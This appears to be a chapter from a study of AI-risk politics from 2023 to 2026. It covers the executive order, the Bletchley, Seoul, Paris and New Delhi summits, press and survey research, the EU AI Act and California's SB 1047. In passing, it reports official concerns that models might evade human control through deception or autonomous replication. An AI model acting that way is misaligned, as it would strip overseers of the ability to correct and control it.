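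### Commitments, forums and an executive order

The White House obtained the first promises about what companies would do, which President Joe Biden announced on 21 July. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI voluntarily committed to have their systems tested by insiders and outsiders before release, protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and develop ways to mark content made by AI. Eight more companies joined in September. Meta took part even though its leaders had not signed the extinction statement. Companies faced no penalty for breaking these promises, and a company that already planned such tests gave up little by making them.

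Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer held nine closed-door AI Insight Forums between September and December. Musk, Altman, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and leaders of unions and civil rights groups attended the first, on 13 September. Schumer said afterwards that everyone had raised a hand when he asked whether government should have a role in regulating AI. The forums brought in people and subjects that the spring warnings had mostly left out, including elections, copyright and national security. One forum was about "doomsday scenarios". Congress passed no major AI safety law that year.

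Biden went beyond voluntary promises on 30 October. *Executive Order 14110* (2023) used the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence, to require companies developing the most powerful models to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected their model weights and how the models had performed in safety tests. Until officials set a better threshold, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Outside estimates put GPT-4 below the general threshold, so the rule mainly covered future models.

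The order's legal definition also specified what made such a model dangerous. It might help non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. The White House had set aside the last of these worries in 2016.

The reporting rule was much weaker than Altman's proposed licence, because a company only had to inform the government and could continue training. It was also a small part of a long order. Harris and Jaikaran (2024), in *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, count more than 100 actions for over 50 federal bodies, and Biden's eight principles included support for workers, civil rights, privacy and competition. A later president can cancel an executive order without Congress, and Donald Trump had cancelled this one by the time his own AI order appeared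 in the Federal Register (2025).

### The Bletchley summit

The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, hosted about 150 people at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre, on 1 and 2 November. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. They accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or accidental, and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. The declaration does not use the word "extinction". The countries promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and develop risk-based policies, while recognising that national approaches might differ.

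The summit brought other governments into what had been largely an American debate. China's agreement mattered most, because a common argument against restricting American companies is that the United States would fall behind China. But the agreed text was bound to be general, since China, the United States and 26 other countries all had to accept it, and it set no limits on any model.

On the second day, a smaller group went further and agreed on a plan for governments to help test the next generation of models before release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the European Union and companies including OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI in this group, but not China. Britain announced an AI Safety Institute to do such testing, and Bengio agreed to lead an international report on the science.

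Participants left the harder proposals for later summits in South Korea and France, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Some suggested that voluntary commitments would eventually need to become legally binding. Another proposal was to presume that a model is dangerous until its developer proves otherwise, at least above certain levels of capability. Nothing agreed in 2023 put that burden of proof on companies.

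### What set off the surge

Downs thought a dramatic series of events usually begins the second stage of the cycle, but he added "or for other reasons", so the lack of one would not refute him. The most likely trigger of the 2023 surge was the release of ChatGPT and then GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute and Musk had warned about AI in 2015 without much effect on governments. Their central argument had changed little by 2023, but people could now use the systems it was about.

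The people who acted also gave progress in AI as their reason. The pause letter's signatories wanted labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Biden wrote that "the rapid speed at which AI capabilities are advancing" compelled the United States to lead, and those at Bletchley thought there was little time to act because considerably more powerful models were due the next year. OpenAI's earlier model GPT-3 could already write fluent text in 2020, but it caused no comparable political response. This suggests that progress in AI attracts much wider attention when ordinary people can see it than when only specialists can.

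Other things had changed since 2015, so the comparison is imperfect. The heads of leading labs and some of the most cited computer scientists had joined the warnings. Campaigners had also planned the letter and the statement to attract attention, and journalists responded. Newspaper coverage grew and became more negative after ChatGPT's release, according to a study of headlines described in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024). ChatGPT probably made the surge possible, while the campaigns helped turn interest in the chatbot into worry about extinction.

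### Alarm without much euphoria

The second stage also requires confidence that society can solve the problem, and there was some in 2023. The pause letter's signatories wrote that society had paused other dangerous technologies, such as human cloning, and added, "We can do so here." They expected six months to be long enough for useful work on safety protocols. The Center for AI Safety cited successful cooperation on nuclear risk as a precedent. The UK government (2023) announced the Bletchley Declaration as a "world-first agreement" during the summit.

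Most of this confidence was about starting to address the risks. Participants at Bletchley acknowledged that a single summit could not resolve the challenges, and they mainly promised to understand the risks better. Altman and Marcus had asked for an agency without claiming that it would make AI safe. A week before the summit, Sunak said that people should not lose sleep over extinction and that Britain would not rush to regulate. Investors and users were euphoric about AI itself, but the enthusiasm Downs described was about solving the problem.

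The weaker belief that society can do something effective would also satisfy Downs's second stage, and many politicians seem to have held it. By that standard 2023 fits, though with far less optimism than Downs saw in the War on Poverty. The evidence is also one-sided, because it comes from politicians, companies and campaigners, while Downs was writing about the public mood. If expectations were modest, there was less enthusiasm to lose when the costs became clear, and his third stage should be milder for AI than for the problems he described.

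### A surge without a disaster

The panic-neglect account fits 2023 less well, because governments acted before any disaster. AI had already contributed to fraud, discrimination and disinformation, but nobody at Bletchley could point to a catastrophe it had caused. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, said that pandemics "were not on the public's radar before COVID-19" and that it was not too early to set up institutions for AI. He was asking governments to prepare in advance, which the World Bank's working group had found they rarely do.

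Governments spent little on AI risk in 2023 compared with what they spend on epidemics. The US Congress had approved billions of dollars for Ebola, but it passed no emergency funding for AI safety that year. Britain had committed an initial £100 million to the taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute. The sums are not directly comparable, because an epidemic needs clinics and treatment at once. Still, governments found it easier to make declarations about a future danger than to spend heavily on it.

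The lack of a disaster also affects how attention could fade. In 2023 people were reacting partly to forecasts, and each month without a catastrophe could make those forecasts seem less credible, even if AI systems were becoming more dangerous.

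## What the press and the public did in 2023

In 2023, politicians, executives and scientists wrote letters, held hearings and attended a summit. But Downs's second stage is about the public, who may have been less interested in the dangers of AI than in a clever new chatbot. Several research teams have since examined what the press published in those months, and a few have asked people what they thought.

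### More coverage, and more of it about danger

In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) compared news coverage of AI in the six months before and after ChatGPT's release. They used Google to search 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites (eight American, five British and five Indian) and found 5,846 articles that mentioned AI. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842, a little over sixfold, although the paper's abstract gives the increase as tenfold. The real increase may be smaller, because Google seems to favour recent articles.

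Ryazanov and colleagues then ran the 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI through software that tags words by the kind of situation they describe. The word "warn", for example, gets a tag for a warning. They picked out the tags related to danger, such as risks, weapons and theft. The share of articles with at least one of these tags rose from 37.7 per cent to 44.8 per cent, and the share of tags that were warnings tripled.

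Articles also mentioned AI a third more often after ChatGPT's release, which by itself made an article more likely to mention danger. But danger's share of all tags, which does not depend on article length, also rose, from 1.76 per cent to 2.19 per cent, so the press did put more emphasis on danger. More than half of the later articles still had no danger tag. The averages imply that the number of articles touching on danger grew much more, from about 50 a month before the release to nearly 380 after it, mostly because there were so many more articles about AI.

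Two of the researchers also read 400 of the sentences with danger tags, half from before the release and half from after. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the earlier sentences and about two-thirds of the later ones. In the rest of the earlier sentences, AI was harmless, helpful or only loosely connected to the danger.

The study covers the period up to 31 May 2023, the day after the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction. It therefore includes the pause letter, but almost none of the reaction to the statement and nothing about the Bletchley summit. It also averages the excitement of ChatGPT's first weeks with the warnings of the spring, so the press may have been more alarmed by May than these figures suggest.

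### Extinction as a minor theme

Most of the newly reported danger was misuse, such as sophisticated email fraud and cheating in school exams. Vague threats also rose, from about 15 per cent of the sentences the two researchers read to about 30 per cent. About 1.9 per cent of articles mentioned artificial general intelligence (AI that could do a wide range of tasks as well as people) both before the release (15 articles) and after it (100 articles). Some of the vague threats may have alluded to extinction, so coverage of that subject could have grown more than this count implies.

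Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, covered more countries and a longer period. They collected 42,853 English-language articles about AI, published by national news outlets in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024, and used the language model GPT-4o to identify and sort the harms in them, which it found in 16,312 articles. About half of these (50.6 per cent) covered societal risks such as job losses and political deception, and a third covered legal risks and risks to people's rights, such as privacy violations and discrimination. Only 7.24 per cent covered existential risks.

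GPT-4o and the human coders often put the same harm in different categories. The figures also combine almost three years, so they cannot show whether coverage of existential risk peaked in 2023. But even if the true share of articles discussing existential risk was twice as large, most articles about the harms of AI did not discuss it.

Swedish opinion pages had a similar balance. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) found 74 opinion pieces that were really about AI in leading Swedish newspapers from January 2000 to 25 October 2023. Three academics classified the main argument of each. They found no argument about risk in 32 pieces, a concrete short-term risk such as biased facial recognition in 31, and a hypothetical or existential risk in 11. The number of pieces rose markedly from January 2023, mainly because more people wrote about short-term risk.

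Academics wrote eight of the 11 pieces on long-term risk, but the sample is small and a single mathematician wrote four of them. Swedish politicians wrote none, although American senators and the British prime minister discussed such risks in public that year. As a possible explanation, Bruinsma and colleagues suggest that the important decisions were being made in the European Union.

In South Korea, generative AI was largely a business story. Kim and Jung (2025), in *How Generative AI Went From Innovation to Risk*, collected 56,468 articles mentioning it from January 2023 to June 2024 on Naver, the country's largest news portal, along with 68,393 of the most-liked reader comments. Software grouped passages with similar wording into topics. The six largest topics in the news were business uses, robots, new products such as Microsoft's Copilot, the chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix, company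 profits, and investing in shares. None of the six was about danger, but together they made up only about 12 per cent of the sentences, so there were many smaller topics. Readers' comments were also mostly about shares, phones and technology companies, though some complained about cryptocurrency losses and the regulation of games.

Kim and Jung also measured how closely the wording of these topics matched 22 risks that other researchers had listed. The news topics were closest to cybersecurity and the comment topics to misuse. Job losses were among the top five risks only in the comments. These differences are slight, and the list did not include extinction. Kim and Jung did not compare earlier articles with later ones, so despite the paper's title, they provide no evidence that Korean discussion moved from innovation to risk. Their results are better evidence that the news can cover a new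 technology heavily as an investment while giving little space to its dangers.

### What Dutch readers thought of ChatGPT

*The next media-fueled moral technology panic?* (Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues, 2025) examined both news coverage of ChatGPT in the Netherlands and whether people there were worried. The researchers expected to see the beginnings of a moral panic, which in sociology means a short period of intense public hostility towards something that people see as a far greater threat than it is. They surveyed the same adults four times between January and October 2023, starting with 1,212 people and ending with 750, and analysed 2,056 Dutch news articles about ChatGPT from the same months.

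Participants who had heard of ChatGPT rated how large its effect on society would be and whether it would make society worse or better. The table shows their average ratings.

| | January/February | March/April | July/August | September/October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had heard of ChatGPT | 56% | 73% | 84% | 88% |
| Size of effect (1 = none, 7 = large) | 4.83 | 5.17 | 5.09 | 5.11 |
| Direction of effect (1 = worse, 7 = better) | 3.58 | 3.32 | 3.54 | 3.59 |

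People learned about ChatGPT very quickly, and those whose usual newspapers and websites covered it more learned about it sooner. But Dubèl and colleagues found no sign of a moral panic. In their statistical models, people came to expect ChatGPT to have a slightly smaller and slightly better effect. News attention to ChatGPT rose and then declined, and the share of negative sentences about it fell.

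The averages in the table differ a little from the models' results. The expected effect rose between the first two rounds, and opinion became more negative in March and April, around the time of the pause letter, before recovering by the summer. The models don't capture these changes because they predict each answer partly from the same person's previous one, so they use the first round only as a baseline. The spring dip in opinion was small, about a fifth of the usual spread in people's answers. It may not mean that anyone changed their mind, because each round added people who had only just heard of ChatGPT. At most, people were briefly and mildly alarmed in the spring.

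Dubèl and colleagues also found no link between the tone of the news people usually read and their opinion of ChatGPT. This evidence is weaker, because they estimated exposure from people's reading habits without knowing which articles they had read. Online panels may also attract people who like technology.

The larger limitation is that the survey was about ChatGPT and did not ask about extinction or future AI systems. Someone could find ChatGPT harmless and still fear its successors. The average answer was also slightly negative in every round, so people were a little wary from the start.

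These results do not fit the tech panic account well. Grady and Castro placed generative AI in their Rising Panic stage in May 2023, but Dutch opinion had dipped only slightly and was about to recover. If there was a panic that spring, it was probably among politicians, experts and some journalists. Dubèl and colleagues add that a public panic could still come later, since earlier panics were often about children, who were not yet using ChatGPT much.

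### Whether warnings of extinction distract from present harms

Some AI researchers objected in 2023 that talk of extinction would draw attention away from harm that AI was already doing. Timnit Gebru and her co-authors made this argument in reply to the pause letter, and a *Nature* editorial that year was titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". If people can only worry about so much at once, more fear of extinction should leave them less worried about bias or disinformation.

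Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms*, tested whether warnings of catastrophe make people less concerned about the harms AI is already causing. They ran three experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, and preregistered them, recording their plans before collecting the data. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits, and then said how worried they were. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. Whichever headlines they read, people worried much more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

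This agrees with what Sisco and colleagues found about worry over climate change during COVID-19. Coverage in 2023 also supports this, because stories about fraud and other misuse increased along with the warnings.

The experiments don't fully answer the critics, because reading a few headlines is very different from following months of coverage. The critics also worried about what governments and researchers would work on, and a legislature can run out of time for present harms even if voters are as worried about them as before.

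### Whether the extinction statement moved the public

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) accept that the Center for AI Safety's statement won more attention than any similar effort. But they see "little strong evidence" that it and other prominent warnings increased public interest in regulating AI. They want campaigners to talk about jobs and children instead, so this conclusion suits their argument.

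Their most direct evidence is from online searches. Searches for "AI extinction" remained very low through the pause letter, the statement and Bletchley, while searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when the press reported suicides linked to chatbots. This is some evidence against a surge of public interest in 2023, but people can worry about AI without typing either phrase. If the data are scaled to their highest point, as in Google Trends, a large spike in 2025 would also make smaller ones in 2023 hard to see.

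Trippenbach and colleagues also cite polls in which around 60 per cent of people consistently said they were concerned about losing control of AI, though other polls they cite were mixed. The steady share does not suggest that the warnings had a growing effect, but without a comparable figure from before May 2023, the polls can't show what effect the statement had. In June 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed about 10,000 people in five countries, and AI ranked below problems such as war, climate change and unemployment, though people may have been more interested in AI in 2023.

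The rest of their case is that such warnings should fail because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to dangers that nobody has experienced. Yet one of their examples of successful persuasion is *The Day After*, the 1983 film about nuclear war. They say that its viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that many could remember the Second World War. This distinction is reasonable, but it implies that people will sometimes face the prospect of mass death if they can picture it. In the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, the catastrophic headlines did raise concern, which also counts against the idea that people simply dismiss these warnings.

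In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, who repeatedly chose the most and least compelling messages from sets of four. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk came last. The method only ranks messages against each other, so even the lowest-ranked could still persuade people, and choosing a message in a survey is much easier than contacting a politician. But the result fits the experiments, because people can become more worried about extinction and still find job losses a better reason to act.

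Their claim is therefore fair if it means that nobody has shown that public interest in regulation rose, but they have not shown that the statement had no effect. The statement's organisers also wanted to make extinction an acceptable subject in public debate, which can happen without a mass movement.

### What the public had discovered

By the end of 2023, much of the public had discovered ChatGPT, but it is much less clear that they had discovered AI risk as a problem in Downs's sense. The alarm he described was weak in the Dutch panel. None of these studies measured whether people believed society could solve the problem, so they provide no evidence of public euphoria either. One Dutch panel can't represent other countries, especially the United States, where most of the warnings were made. But the evidence suggests that politicians, experts and part of the press entered the second stage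 in 2023 while many ordinary people were still in the first, at least on the gravest risks.

If most people had never been very interested in AI risk, the public boredom in Downs's theory could not explain a fall in political attention after 2023, and researchers would have to look instead at what politicians and companies stood to lose. A later wave of public alarm would also be the first, so it could be much larger than the revivals Downs expected.

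## Costs and opposition in 2024

No agreement made in 2023 forced a company to hold back a model. From November of that year, politicians considered measures that might do so, and those who would bear the cost began to object. This resembles the third stage of Downs's cycle, in which the public gradually learns how expensive a solution is, but companies and governments can resist a cost that most voters have never heard of. The table lists four measures from late 2023 to the end of 2024.

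| Case | Measure proposed | Cost named | Who named it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, late 2023 | Binding rules for developers of general-purpose models | Loss of Europe's own AI companies | Mistral, Aleph Alpha and the French, German and Italian governments | Lighter rules for most models and stricter ones for the largest |
| US Senate roadmap, May 2024 | A "risk regime" for committees to design | Slower innovation and ground lost to China | Senators | No comprehensive law by the end of 2024 |
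| Seoul summit, May 2024 | Company safety frameworks with limits on acceptable risk | Giving up a model that exceeds the limits | The companies, which would set the limits | 16 companies signed, with no penalty for breach |
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | Enforceable safety plans for the largest models | Harm to start-ups and open models, and lost investment | AI companies, investors, some researchers and members of Congress | The legislature passed it and the governor vetoed it |

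### The OpenAI board

On 17 November 2023, two weeks after the Bletchley summit, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. The directors said only that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They governed a nonprofit that controlled the business and owed its first duty to humanity, so in principle they could put safety ahead of profit. But more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and Altman returned within five days. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had removed him, lost their seats. Both had links to effective altruism, a movement in which many people regard AI as a threat to human survival.

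Many commentators treated this as a defeat for safety. Kevin Roose's column in the *New York Times* was headlined "A.I. Belongs to the Capitalists Now", and the investor Vinod Khosla blamed effective altruism for putting the benefits of AI at risk. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds research on AI safety, concluded that the world should not rely on voluntary governance of this kind. Toner and McCauley argued much the same in *The Economist* in May 2024 and called for regulation.

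The board's silence about why it dismissed Altman did much to damage safety arguments. The directors had not accused him of building anything dangerous, and OpenAI reported in March 2024 that a law firm's review had found that concerns about product safety did not lead to the dismissal. Because the directors explained so little, other people supplied the explanation, and those who worried about extinction came to look willing to wreck a successful company without giving a reason. The costs were also unusually clear, because employees were about to sell shares and Microsoft had invested billions of dollars.

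### General-purpose models in the EU AI Act

Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, said that week that the turmoil at OpenAI showed why Europe could not depend on voluntary agreements. Three of the EU's largest governments had just proposed relying on them.

They disagreed with the Parliament over general-purpose models, also called foundation models, which companies train once and then build into many products. In June 2023 the Parliament had voted to impose obligations on developers of these models. In November, France and Germany asked the other negotiators to drop the rules under discussion, and the Parliament's representatives ended a meeting early. Kai Zenner, an adviser to a German member of the Parliament, said he would have put the chance of agreement that day at 10 per cent at most, according to IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock AI Act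 negotiations move forward under pressure*.

Italy then joined France and Germany in a paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). The three governments supported the Act as a whole but wanted rules that encouraged innovation and competition. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models and opposed "un-tested norms", according to Reuters' *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation* (2023). Under this plan, the law would cover ChatGPT but not GPT-4, its underlying model, as Fortune (2023) explained.

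They argued that risk comes from how people use a model. The same model can suggest recipes or screen job applicants, and only the second use is likely to need much oversight. Compliance also costs a small company proportionally more than a large one. ITPro's *France, Germany, and Italy align themselves on AI regulation* reports that Cédric O, a former French digital minister who had become a co-founder of the start-up Mistral and a lobbyist for it, warned that the Act could kill the company. If he was right, rules meant to restrain powerful developers would have left Europe dependent on the American ones.

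This argument is weaker for dangers that are easier to deal with at the source. If a model can help design a weapon, every company that builds a product on it has the same problem, and few can examine the model as well as its developer can. On 28 November, AI experts warned the German government that leaving foundation models out would be a historic failure.

Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), which campaigns against corporate lobbying, traced the governments' position to two start-ups. Mistral had 22 employees and access to President Emmanuel Macron. Its German counterpart, Aleph Alpha, had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023, and argued in its lobbying papers that the law should regulate uses, not models. As a minister in 2022, O had said that Europe needed more regulation, even if that meant having different rules from America. The group has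 an interest in stressing the companies' influence, but the German government did adopt Aleph Alpha's argument.

Negotiators reached a deal in December after 36 hours of talks. They removed most of the duties the Parliament had wanted, kept transparency rules for general-purpose models, and added stricter duties for models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Corporate Europe Observatory thought only GPT-4 met that threshold at the time. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, then called the Act "perfectly manageable". Either the negotiators had removed a real threat to his company, or the company had exaggerated it. In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which weakened the case for a sovereign European industry, although Microsoft invested only €15 million.

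Opposition therefore weakened the rules without blocking them. Although the three governments had asked only for codes of conduct, the largest models still came under binding law, which the EU would begin to enforce later.

### Washington and Seoul in May 2024

In the United States, the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, which had organised the AI Insight Forums, published its conclusions on 15 May 2024. It asked Congress to spend at least $32 billion a year on AI innovation outside defence, a figure an earlier national security commission had recommended. Some of the money would go to testing and the US AI Safety Institute, and some to chips, robotics and new materials. Most of this spending would advance the technology that caused the concern, so it was not the kind of cost Downs had in mind.

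The senators were less definite about risk. They encouraged companies not to release systems that fell short of industry standards, and asked Senate committees to work out when the law should require tests before release. They also asked the committees to estimate how likely artificial general intelligence was and how dangerous it would be. They did not take up the licensing agency that Altman had proposed a year earlier. They wanted any rules on risk to allow for continued innovation, and warned that China was racing ahead on self-driving vehicles.

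Senator Chuck Schumer, who led the Senate AI working group, called innovation his "North Star" but said that the forums had also produced broad agreement on the need for guardrails (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap*, 2024). He expected committees to turn the roadmap into separate bills. The law firm Mintz already thought a comprehensive law unlikely in that Congress (*Senate Leadership Releases Sweeping AI Policy Agenda*, 2024), and Congress did not pass one.

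*US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) collected responses to the roadmap. IBM's chief executive praised it, while most civil society groups were critical. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute called the forums "a stalling tactic", and Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the choice between innovation and regulation false. Most of the critics wanted protection from discrimination, fraud and loss of privacy, and few mentioned catastrophe. So the people who most wanted regulation that spring were often worried about different harms than the signatories of the extinction statement.

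A week later, Britain and South Korea held a smaller successor to the Bletchley summit, partly online. Sixteen companies, including Zhipu.ai of China, agreed to publish frameworks that would define when a severe risk became intolerable. They promised "not [to] develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below that level, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. This was potentially the most expensive promise the industry had made, since a developer could lose everything it had spent on a model. But each company would choose its own limit and would bear that loss only if a model exceeded it. Yoshua Bengio welcomed the pledge but said regulation would have to accompany it.

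There was already some reason for doubt. Around the time of Bletchley, four developers had agreed to open their models to testing before release, a much smaller sacrifice for a company than abandoning a model. Politico reported in April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute pre-release access, as Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* noted.

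World leaders at Seoul called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals". *The global AI safety movement is already dead*, in *Fast Company Middle East*, was premature in treating the shorter guest list as a sign of waning interest. The Canadian and Dutch governments had said in April that they would not attend, according to Reuters' *Second global AI safety summit faces thorny questions, less crowd* (2024), but both countries are listed as signatories of the ministers' statement in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). China, which had signed at Bletchley, is not listed.

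The ministers were also more specific about danger than in 2023. They named deception and autonomous replication among the ways a model might escape human oversight, and planned to define thresholds for severe risk. Japan, South Korea and Canada had announced their own safety institutes. *The AI Seoul Summit*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, acknowledged that the wider agenda had diluted the focus on safety, but described lower attendance as normal for a "mini summit".

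### California's SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener's bill would have turned promises like those made at Seoul into law. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 operations, the same computing threshold as in Biden's executive order. Developers would have had to submit safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to shut down models they directly controlled. The attorney general could have held them liable if such a model caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). The bill was meant to prevent "critical harms" such as major cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction (Gluck, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, 2024).

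OpenAI opposed the bill, writing to Wiener in August that it would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California, and that the federal government should handle risks to national security. The preference for federal oversight fits Altman's 2023 request for a federal agency, but the bill required no licence and was much milder than his proposal. Meta and Google also objected, although both had signed the Seoul commitments. Their main objection was to legal liability, because they had already promised to write safety plans.

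Opponents had a serious argument that the risk of liability could discourage developers from publishing open models, whose weights anyone can download. A developer can't recall published weights or foresee everything that strangers will do with them. If developers stopped publishing, university researchers and start-ups that rely on free models would lose them, and a few large companies would control the technology. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li warned of this in August. By then, lawmakers had limited the shutdown duty to models under the developer's control, but some uncertainty about liability remained.

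This also complicates Wiener's reply that the bill would exempt most start-ups. West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024) reported that the bill applied only to companies that spent more than $100 million on training a model or $10 million on adapting one. A small company could be exempt from the bill and still suffer if its supplier stopped releasing models.

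The threat to investment was less convincing. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reports that the rules would have applied to any company that did business in California and met the thresholds. A developer therefore could not have escaped them just by moving its offices to Texas. Investors might still have put less money into large models generally, since even a small legal risk is worth considering when a training run costs $100 million.

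The bill also had powerful supporters. Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and Elon Musk backed it, although it could have covered Musk's own AI company. After amendments, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it still found parts of the bill "concerning or ambiguous". The Assembly passed it by 49 votes to 15, but Nancy Pelosi, a California congresswoman and former Speaker of the House, criticised it as a threat to innovation, according to JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024).

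Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that selecting models by their cost and computing power could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to a large model's basic functions, whether or not anyone used the model in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems could do. He also said that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

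Newsom's demand for evidence is the hardest objection to answer. Nobody had shown that a 2024 model could cause a catastrophe, the methods for testing models were immature, and a law based on a poor measure could misdirect effort for years. But the strongest evidence would come from an actual catastrophe, and Newsom agreed that California could not wait for one. Safety plans might also have produced some of the evidence he wanted. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) replied that most of the bill's requirements amounted to having a safety policy, disclosing it and following it.

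Newsom explicitly disagreed with people who said there was no problem to solve, so his veto gives little support to the tech panic account. It fits Downs's account better, since Newsom worried about "curtailing the very innovation" that served the public, but his main complaint was that the bill aimed at the wrong target. He had signed more than a dozen other AI bills in the previous month, on specific risks such as deepfakes.

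After the veto, little remained except a promise of further study, which Li would help lead. Wiener said the developers now faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", according to Legal Dive. California passed a narrower law the following year.

### Who learned of the costs

None of these measures would have required ChatGPT users to make a sacrifice as obvious as driving less. Developers and their investors would have borne the immediate costs, which would have reached everyone else as fewer jobs, slower progress or the loss of free models. The warnings about these costs came from companies and politicians, often in letters and private meetings. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, 78 per cent of senior European Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023 were with corporate interests.

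Polls on SB 1047 come closest to showing how the public might have reacted to the costs. The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, found that most Californians supported the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed it, commissioned a poll in which respondents heard about fines on small start-ups and companies leaving the state, and more of them opposed the bill than supported it. Both sponsors had a stake in the results, and neither poll followed the same people over time. But the contrast suggests that support was shallow and many people had not considered the costs until a pollster described them.

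Downs's mechanism may therefore work on the public when someone explains what solutions would cost, but there is little sign that it had done so by the end of 2024. Companies and governments had learned what some solutions would cost them and acted on it, though most voters had not yet had to choose whether to accept such costs.

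## The turn to competitiveness in 2025 and early 2026

In 2024, companies and a few governments argued that safety rules would cost too much. A new US administration adopted that argument as policy in January 2025, and the international summits that began at Bletchley shifted to investment and access. Most of the evidence for this change is in official texts, where officials explained why they were turning to other subjects and sometimes still discussed catastrophe.

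### Four summits

Of the summits in the series, only the one at Bletchley had "safety" in its name. France hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi a year later, the first in the series to be held in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*).

The table compares the four declarations. The word counts cover the body of each text and include forms such as "risks" and "risk-based".

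| | Bletchley, November 2023 | Seoul (leaders), May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | AI Safety Summit | AI Seoul Summit | AI Action Summit | AI Impact Summit |
| Countries endorsing, besides the EU | 28 | 10 | About 60 | 87 |
| United States | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| China | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Uses of "risk" | 18 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
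| Uses of "safety" | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Catastrophic harm | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (Digital Watch, 2025), signed in Paris, lists access to AI, innovation, jobs and sustainability among its priorities. It mentions risk only once, in a promise to keep addressing the risks of AI to "information integrity". It praises the earlier summits for advancing cooperation on safety but does not mention the international scientific report led by Yoshua Bengio, published less than two weeks before. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a missed opportunity.

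In New Delhi, governments went further in the same direction. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026) uses the word "voluntary" ten times, and its short passage on "secure and trusted AI" recommends technical solutions and voluntary measures led by industry. *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (The Week, 2026) credits India with widening an agenda that had centred on frontier risks and guardrails up to and including the Paris summit, but the summit texts suggest that most of the change had already happened by Paris.

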